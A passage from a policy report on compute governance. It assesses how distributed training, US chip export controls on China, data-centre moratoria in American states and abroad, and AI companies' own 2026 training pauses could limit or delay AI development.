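That conclusion assumes that frontier runs keep growing. A successful halt would stop that growth, giving distributed projects a fixed target. At 20-fold growth a year, they would go from Covenant-72B's compute to Grok 4's in just over two years, and better methods could shorten the wait. But that growth rate comes from a period when these projects were legal and could buy chips freely. A network limited to the scale of Folding@home would also fall far short of Grok 4's compute, although it might eventually match Grok 4's ability if methods kept improving.

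Post-training may be easier to spread across many sites, because each site can attempt problems separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 appeared to perform worse than the model it started from, although the distributed method may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect used an ordinary cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger successor.

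### What this means for limits on large sites

Limits on large data centres can still work today despite projects that pool chips over the internet. The largest documented run by such a project used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and its participants still needed expensive data-centre chips. A rule that caps each site separately is a more immediate weakness, because a large company could comply with it and still use several sites for one training run, with some loss of efficiency. To prevent this, a government would have to limit the total compute of the run, wherever the chips were.

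Kryś and colleagues expect such a limit to become harder to enforce. If several cloud providers each host part of a run, none of them may see the total, so the authorities would need the providers to identify their customers and share information. If a run had no central operator, nobody could obey an order to stop it. But Kryś and colleagues argue that limits on compute, including export controls, will remain important because distributed training does not reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Large companies can also adopt any improvement in these methods, which would help them keep their lead.

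Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. The strictest treaty proposal listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would regulate clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which each Covenant site would have just exceeded. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of each unmonitored cluster, so that it would be hard to fit a large model on one. This would be less effective against methods like Agora's, which divide the model among participants. If the memory limit proved insufficient, Barnett would lower the permitted cluster size, although inspectors would then have to monitor many more owners.

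Barnett's plan for a halt would also restrict research on distributed training. Google DeepMind and others have already published the main methods, so such a rule could only slow further improvements. It would affect legitimate work too. Companies use the same techniques to cope with broken chips and make use of older hardware, and Kryś and colleagues point out that distributed training could let hospitals or other owners of private data contribute to a model without sharing the data.

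## US export controls on AI chips for China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These export controls are the largest attempt yet to limit compute, so they are the best available evidence of how soon such a limit takes effect and how much hardware gets past it.

US export controls on AI chips aim to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them. They were never meant to halt AI everywhere. Nvidia can sell a chip in Texas that it cannot sell in Shanghai, so the controls change who has processing power without necessarily reducing the total. China's government also resists the controls, whereas a treaty would start with the consent of the states it bound. It is hard to judge whether the controls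 are achieving even their own aim. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that the US has yet to settle what end state they should bring about or how to measure success.

### What the controls cover

The rules for chips rely on a score called total processing performance. It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

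1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists the October 2023 thresholds. The strictest controls apply to any chip that scores 4,800 or more. A second test, "performance density", divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres to cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine to match a banned one. A chip that scores 2,400 is covered if its density is at least 1.6, and one that scores 1,600 is covered if its density is at least 3.2.

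Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to fit just below these thresholds, with a score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. The thresholds covered arithmetic performance but not memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it useful for inference.

The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, to keep China from making the chips it cannot buy. In December 2024 BIS added certain high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs. American law applies to many products made abroad if making them depends on American technology. The United States could therefore restrict chips from Taiwanese factories without a treaty, though it needed the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate in restricting some of the machines.

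### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for chips that combine high speed with fast links to other chips, and for chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the test for links, adds the density test and extends the rules to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January to May 2025 | BIS issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, then announces that it will not enforce it |
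| April to August 2025 | The US government blocks sales of the H20, then allows them again |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of chips by Chinese companies, and Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

The 2022 rules restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell Chinese customers the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes how BIS closed this gap by removing the test for data exchange speed. By then Chinese companies had had about a year to stock up.

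The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. It is roughly six times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*, and close to the H100 in speed. Exporters had to show that sales would not reduce supply to American customers, and each chip had to pass independent testing in the United States. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the quantity sold for use in the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

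The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. It wanted technology companies to buy domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a year.

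On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. She gave no reason. The chips were still legal to sell with a licence, so neither the stock in Hong Kong nor Nvidia's decision is good evidence of what the American rules achieve on their own.

### Smuggled chips and foreign subsidiaries

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor or a main source of China's supply.

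The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell its Blackwell chips to China, but a study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers used these chips for training. US officials had already accused two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of using Blackwell chips. The patterns can at most identify the type of chip, so they cannot show how many a developer used or whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia.

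Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance stating that such purchases had required a licence since 2023. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had already obtained Blackwell chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (investingLive, 2026) cited an industry estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported this way. The guidance could limit further purchases, but it let data centres keep using and servicing the chips they had already installed.

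### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot buy a chip can often rent time on one over the internet. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. This appeared to be legal because BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

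The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this trade. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance (about 750 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The limit covers the combined capacity of linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting work among them. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

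BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. Since the same chips can train language models, that exemption will depend on operators knowing what their customers do with them.

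The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would buy 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents at about $15,000 each. This estimate is crude because some of the affected chips would have served customers outside China, but it suggests that renting abroad was a much larger source of compute than smuggling.

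Kress expected no loss of revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the rule will reduce the compute available to Chinese companies and leave the world's total unchanged.

### What Huawei can make

China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei will probably produce 1.5 million of these chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Ascend chips are also much slower than Nvidia's, so Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The top of Epoch's uncertainty range for that share is 6%. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's production for the year.

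High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip production more than anything else. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and Huawei designed them for the stage of inference that suffers least from it. Only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

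The controls on manufacturing have also affected the design of Chinese chips. Huawei's 2025 model, the Ascend 910C, had two large processor dies, and TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of the dies used in these chips. Its successor, the Ascend 950, depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and has dies about 40% smaller, probably because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

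Huawei's chips compare better on price. Epoch AI assumes that the version of the 950 with high-bandwidth memory costs $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. Per dollar, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much processing power but no more memory bandwidth, so Huawei's chips are more competitive for work that depends mainly on memory, including much of inference. Huawei also links more chips into a single system, 384 compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. However, its software is less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

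Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Epoch expects Nvidia's chips to improve quickly enough to keep Huawei three to four years behind until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That looks too pessimistic about Huawei. On Epoch's figures, a 13-fold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output, and a 33-fold increase would be enough even if Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold the following year.

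### The gap in computing capacity

China's share of the world's AI computing power is somewhere between 5% and 15%, depending on the method. Epoch's count by owner gives the low figure, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which counted only the clusters it could identify, found about 15% in 2025. The United States hosted around 75%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). China's share in these estimates excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

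The difference is greater between individual data centres. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The world's largest data centre had about as many in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size.

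Epoch worked out Horinger's growth from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, Huawei's announcements and the chips available at the time. One building was running in June 2025, a second in May 2026 and a third in August. Two more would bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million by then, so the largest American site would have about 26 times Horinger's computing power, up from about 14 times. Horinger may not remain representative, since Huawei could expand faster elsewhere, and according to one unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have 50 buildings.

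The site's computing equipment also needs about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1,100 at OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. China can build power stations quickly, so the extra demand may matter less there than in the United States, but it raises the cost of using more chips to make up for their slow speed.

### How far behind the models are

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

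A compute shortage as large as Horinger's would by itself suggest a longer lag. If the compute needed to match an existing ability falls tenfold a year, a developer with one-fourteenth of the leader's compute should be about 14 months behind. Rented and smuggled chips probably account for part of the difference, and distillation from American models probably accounts for more of it. If American development stopped, Chinese developers would lose that shortcut and depend far more on China's own compute.

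Both measures probably make the gap look smaller than it is. They compare models that outsiders can test, but a company may use a stronger one internally for months before releasing it. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, though this matters less for tasks the testers keep private. Cyber tasks cover only one field.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much AI a country can run. Two countries may have equally capable models while one has enough chips to run twenty times as many copies. That difference affects how many customers a company can serve, how many experiments its researchers can run and how much work AI agents can do. Chinese companies' shortage of H200 and Ascend chips may therefore lead first to slower services and fewer experiments, which a test of their best model would not detect.

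### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

The best-known argument that the controls had failed was based on the work of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund. In January 2025 it released R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, on mathematics and programming tests. Reports that R1 had cost less than $6 million to train contributed to a one-day fall of almost $600 billion in Nvidia's market value.

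That figure was the cost of one training run for V3, the model on which DeepSeek based R1. The company's technical report on V3 gave the time used as 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek later said that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000. Neither amount covers salaries, data or earlier experiments, which the V3 report excluded. They also leave out the purchase of the hardware. The V3 run used 2,048 chips for almost two months, and at $30,000 each those chips would cost about $61 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. The servers also did other work, so $1.6 billion is not the cost of R1, but it is a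 better guide to what a competitor would need to reach the same position.

The final training run still used relatively little computing power, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly a sixth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used. A Chinese company could repeat it in around five months by renting 750 H100s, about the most the newest rule allows.

R1 is weak evidence about the controls as they later stood, because the H800 chips DeepSeek used were legal to buy until late 2023. It does show how a restriction can shape engineering, since DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication and cope with the H800's slower links. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips.

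Replacing Nvidia's chips proved harder than using fewer of them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run for R1's successor on Huawei's hardware and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training, keeping Huawei's for inference.

V4 followed in April 2026. DeepSeek says the larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each word fragment, and was trained on more than 32 trillion fragments. That implies about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, nearly three times as much as V3. At V3's cost per operation, training would have cost about $16 million, again excluding research and hardware. At the long-term growth rate for frontier models, training compute would have increased more than eightfold over the same 16 months. DeepSeek also redesigned the model to need only about a tenth of its predecessor's working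 memory for very long texts, which helps a company short of high-bandwidth memory.

According to a reader's comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk, V4 ran on Huawei chips from the day of its release, and large Chinese companies soon placed bulk orders for the chips. This is weak evidence, but it fits Huawei's plans for 2026. Running a model on domestic chips is also much easier than training one on them, and US officials claim that DeepSeek trained on smuggled or otherwise banned Nvidia Blackwell chips. The strongest claim of domestic training comes from another company, Meituan, which says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether this is even technically plausible.

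### Are the controls working?

Supporters of the controls argue that the measures take time to work. Huawei used much of its stockpile of foreign memory and processors on its 2025 chips, and Epoch expects the rest to be gone by the end of 2026. The memory controls of December 2024 would then take full effect only about two years after BIS announced them. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage to worsen as demand grows. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) quotes Lennart Heim of RAND, who argues that an advantage in compute becomes a broader economic advantage over time.

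Critics argue that the controls have helped China become a stronger competitor. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that compute-efficient Chinese open-weight models are gaining users worldwide, and that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and train some. A Huawei executive quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* claimed that domestic chip companies had largely overcome the restrictions.

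Huawei has an obvious interest in making that claim, and one of its potential customers seems to disagree. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". A company with adequate domestic chips would have little reason to mind losing access to rented American ones.

The critics have a stronger case about incentives. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it will accept a shortage now to become independent later. But China cannot keep its efficiency gains to itself, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American developers can apply them to far more chips.

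On the available evidence, the controls have widened the gap in compute between the US and China, and will probably keep widening it until at least 2028. They have done much less to hold back Chinese models. Chinese developers have perhaps a tenth of the world's AI hardware and rent some more abroad, yet they have stayed within months of the frontier and improved every year. A measure intended to halt AI development would have to cut compute far more deeply, and in every country at once.

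It would also have to last longer than one government's policy. Washington loosened its rules for the H20 in 2025 and for the H200 in 2026, then tightened them again that November. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump suggested in the same week that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. China has promised countermeasures against the new rule, and did not mention the chips in its account of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

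## Bans and pauses on building data centres

A ban on data centres restricts the buildings that supply advanced chips with power and cooling, whereas export controls restrict who may buy the chips. Each building needs land, permits and usually a grid connection, so a city council or a state governor can block it without an act of Congress or a treaty. More than 100 American communities had enacted moratoria by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

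Most of these communities were worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land use, and any slowdown in AI was a side effect. Their reasons affect how long a ban lasts. If a council objects to the strain on the grid, a developer can offer to pay for its own power station, but that offer would not satisfy someone who objects to AI itself.

### Measures in force or tried

| Place | What the measure stops | Length | Main reasons |
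|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | New sites of 50 megawatts or more | One year from July 2026 | Electricity, water and local effects |
| Texas, grid approvals | Connections for new large data centres | Since August 2026, pending an audit | Grid capacity, water, effects on neighbours |
| Texas, environmental permits | Permits for any data-centre project | 21 September to mid-November 2026 | The same |
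| Maine | New sites of 20 megawatts or more | To November 2027, but the governor vetoed it | Electricity and environment |
| Monterey Park, California | All data centres in the city | Until voters reverse it | Air, drinking water, health, utility rates |
| Amsterdam | New data centres | To at least 2030 | Shortage of grid capacity and space |
| Dublin area | New grid connections for data centres | 2021 to 2025 | Risk to the electricity supply |

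New York's moratorium was the first to cover a whole American state, but it does not apply to sites under 50 megawatts. A site just below that limit could hold some 45,000 H100-equivalents, using OpenAI's figure of 1,100 watts each. Such a site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine weeks at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier.

Maine's legislature passed its bill before New York acted, but MultiState reports that Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Voters in Monterey Park approved that city's ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

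On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) counts five full bans and twelve partial ones among the measures that passed. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most common approach was to cap a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some limits last only 180 days.

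The pause on data-centre permits in Texas lasted less than two months. In August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre that wanted a connection, and he paused approvals for new large ones. In September he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data-centre projects, but its filing system still approved some construction permits automatically (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The regulator then suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and asked for applications on paper.

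Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium of her own. By 16 November the regulator was issuing permits again, and one of the first went to a 750-megawatt gas plant for a SpaceX data centre. The pause on grid approvals remained in place, and ERCOT's audit was due on 10 December. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and wants to stop new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. The legislative session ends on 31 May, but new laws would generally not take effect until September.

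### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced a bill with the same title (H.R. 9442) in the House of Representatives on 24 June. LegiScan, a database of legislation, lists the two as the same bill.

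Unlike the state and local measures, this one is openly about AI. Its findings include the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. The sponsors say they want to slow AI development so that democracy can catch up.

Once the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre. The bill would therefore stop work on half-built sites, which most state and local pauses allow. The ban on upgrades could matter as much. The bill does not define an upgrade, but it counts server racks as part of a data centre, so officials could probably stop owners from replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

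The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts, both typical of AI hardware. A site below 20 megawatts could therefore still be covered. But if officials read "at scale" narrowly, a site just under that limit could be exempt and still hold about 18,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over five months.

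The moratorium has no end date and would remain until Congress passed laws that require the government to review AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains and prevent AI from displacing jobs. The laws would also have to ensure that data centres built afterwards do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, require union jobs and let affected communities refuse a project. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. Congress has struggled for years to pass any broad law on AI, so the ban could last a very long time.

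The bill's enforcement provisions are less developed. The Secretary of Energy could demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for building illegally.

The bill's export clause addresses the possibility that data centre construction would move abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws, including allies. Hardly any country could qualify at first, since the required laws cover labour and subsidies as well as safety. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and most of the chips end up in the United States. If the government could enforce both parts of the bill, it would come close to stopping the installation of new AI hardware worldwide. Enforcement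 would be hardest for chips made in Taiwan, because they need not pass through the United States.

### Prospects after the November elections

Neither bill had moved beyond committee by the time Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 17 November a group of House Democrats called on Congress to pass a national moratorium. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that they included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee that received the House bill, has also supported a moratorium. Republican Senator Josh Hawley urged his colleagues to adopt one before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

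The sponsors will have to start again in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. An analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a similar bill but is unsure how much support it will gain (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats (American Journal News, *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, 2026), fewer than the 60 votes normally needed to pass such a bill or the 67 needed to override a veto. President Trump wants more data centres, and analysts quoted in The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) expect gridlock while he can veto legislation. A national moratorium is therefore unlikely before he leaves office, unless he changes his mind.

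### What happened in Amsterdam and Dublin

A state or local ban prevents companies from adding data centre capacity in one place. Computers already running there can keep training models, and companies can build elsewhere. American state law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review notes that existing data centres may become more valuable, since they face less new competition and can charge higher rents.

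Amsterdam first stopped new data centres in July 2019, together with the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer. A year later the city allowed them again in certain areas, with a limit on their total power. It has since banned new ones until at least 2030, except for projects that already had permission.

Large projects continued elsewhere in the Netherlands. Microsoft and Google expanded at Middenmeer, about 50 kilometres north of Amsterdam, and Google announced another site in the province of Groningen in 2024. These companies had reasons besides the ban to build there, including cheaper land, so it is hard to say how much building the ban displaced. However, Meta abandoned a very large project at Zeewolde in 2022 after local and national opposition, and the Dutch government then confined the largest new sites to two areas of the country.

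Dublin's freeze on new data centres was a limit on grid connections. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether a new data centre would endanger the power supply, and the national operator effectively stopped offering new connections around the capital. But companies with existing contracts kept building and filling their sites. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to official Irish statistics.

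Some developers sought gas connections to generate their own electricity. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the freeze with requirements that new data centres provide generation or storage to match their demand and eventually get most of their electricity from new renewable sources. Over the same period Amazon announced an investment of €15.7 billion in data centres in Aragon, Spain, but this does not show how much it would otherwise have spent in Ireland.

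Singapore offers clearer evidence of relocation. It paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor became one of Asia's fastest-growing locations for them. Training is especially easy to move because it doesn't need to happen near the model's users.

American developers have similar options. *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites a researcher at the consultancy Modo Energy, who said smaller cloud companies might now push harder on projects connected to other grids, such as those of California and the Midwest. The bans on 3 November each cover only one town or county, so a developer might need to move only a few kilometres. Moving gets harder as more places adopt restrictions, and a site with spare electricity may be hard to find at short notice.

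### How much would a one-year stop in Texas delay national growth?

Texas has a larger share of planned American data centres than any other state. The National puts it at 22.8%, based on data from Cleanview, a company that tracks projects. Other estimates range from almost a fifth (The Daily Upside, *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*) to 25–30% (Business Standard, *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*).

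For the national pace of construction, the research firm Rystad Energy forecasts 121 gigawatts of new capacity from 2027 to 2030, or about 30 gigawatts a year, in Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). If Texas builds 22.8% of that, it adds about 6.9 gigawatts a year. Suppose all construction in Texas stops for one year and then resumes at its old pace. The country ends the year 6.9 gigawatts short, and building that much takes the whole country 2.7 months:

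delay = length of stop × Texas share × share of building that does not move

12 months × 0.228 × 1 ≈ 2.7 months

| What happens to the stopped projects | Shortfall after one year | National delay |
|---|---|---|
| None move | 6.9 gigawatts | 2.7 months |
| Half move to other states at once | 3.4 gigawatts | 1.4 months |
| All move, but each starts three months late | 1.7 gigawatts | 3 weeks |
| All move at once | 0 | 0 |

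If no construction moved elsewhere, the estimates of Texas's share imply a delay of 2.4 to 3.6 months, regardless of how much is built in total. S&P Global (2026) expects data centres' demand for grid power to rise from 64.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 183.2 in 2030, or about 24 gigawatts a year. At that slower pace, the shortfall would be 5.4 gigawatts and would still take 2.7 months to make up.

Computing power grows by a larger amount each year, which shortens the delay. If American computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and Texas received 22.8% of the new chips, a one-year stop there would leave the country with 2.16 times its starting level instead of 2.5 times. Without the stop, the country would have reached 2.16 times about two months earlier. Better methods would make up for the missing 14% in about seven weeks, even at the lowest of the main estimates, which is that they cut the compute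 needed to a third each year.

A real pause would probably have less effect. Hinojosa has said hers would apply to new permits, and Modo Energy counts 25 gigawatts already under construction in Texas and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits. At 6.9 gigawatts a year, these would take more than four years to complete. Rystad Energy, by contrast, expects a new pause to affect most of the Texas projects in its forecast. Yet it estimates that a pause from January to September 2027 would delay only about 3 gigawatts, equivalent to five weeks of national construction. If agencies were slow to issue approvals afterwards, the figure would rise to about 7 gigawatts.

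Rystad Energy expects that another year of pauses would leave the country with 170 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177. The difference is close to three months of construction, and most of the delayed capacity would be running a year later.

Ordinary building delays are larger than those caused by bans and pauses. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. E&E News' *Data center construction delays grow* reports an estimate that 30 to 50% of projects planned for 2026 would be delayed, partly by local opposition and partly by shortages of power and grid equipment.

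### Arguments over moratoria

Some of the people who most want AI development to stop consider a data-centre ban inadequate. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, wants an indefinite international moratorium on it. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that governments should target chips because a ban on new buildings is not enough. He also believes the November results expressed a wish to pause AI itself. The ballot measures are poor evidence for that, since they mostly dealt with power demand and land use. The opinion polls he cites are more direct evidence, and he says most Americans would support a pause by American companies even without China.

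A moratorium also does not regulate how companies run their existing data centres. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue that such bans cannot replace oversight and that companies need to be held accountable. This is a strong objection to relying on a building ban alone, but a weaker one to the federal bill, which would keep the ban in place until Congress passed rules for AI products.

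Supporters of the industry mostly respond to the local complaints. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, wants data centres that use 100 megawatts or more to pay the full extra cost of their electricity, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. The group also proposes that data centres disclose their water use and commit to hiring local workers. Trump stresses jobs and tax revenue. PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* found that data centres create local jobs, but fewer than the industry claims.

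Rules on costs may outlast the pauses. From January 2027 Virginia will require large data centres to commit to 14 years of grid service and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. The chips for such a site would cost roughly $14 billion at the prices and power use assumed above. The leading companies could afford the collateral. Speculative developers might not, but Rystad Energy had already given many of their projects little or no weight in its forecast.

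Another common objection is that China would gain on the United States. This is a weak objection to a pause in one state, because American developers would lose a few months of growth at most and could keep training in existing data centres. It is a stronger objection to an indefinite national ban, which could give China time to catch up. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei would need about 16 years to make that many at its expected 2026 output, or a little over four if its output doubled every year. Chinese models could match American ones far sooner, because they are already only months behind.

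The export clause would slow China by cutting off American chips, though it could not stop Huawei. Without the clause, a national ban would still let chip companies sell abroad the hardware that American developers could no longer install.

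## The pauses AI companies made in 2026

A company can stop its own training runs without waiting for a law or a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026 to make time for security and safety work. Neither was trying to halt AI development.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Outside the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Other kinds of training |
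| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Less capable models |
| Anthropic | Some training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | Other training environments |
| Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | Smaller-scale research |

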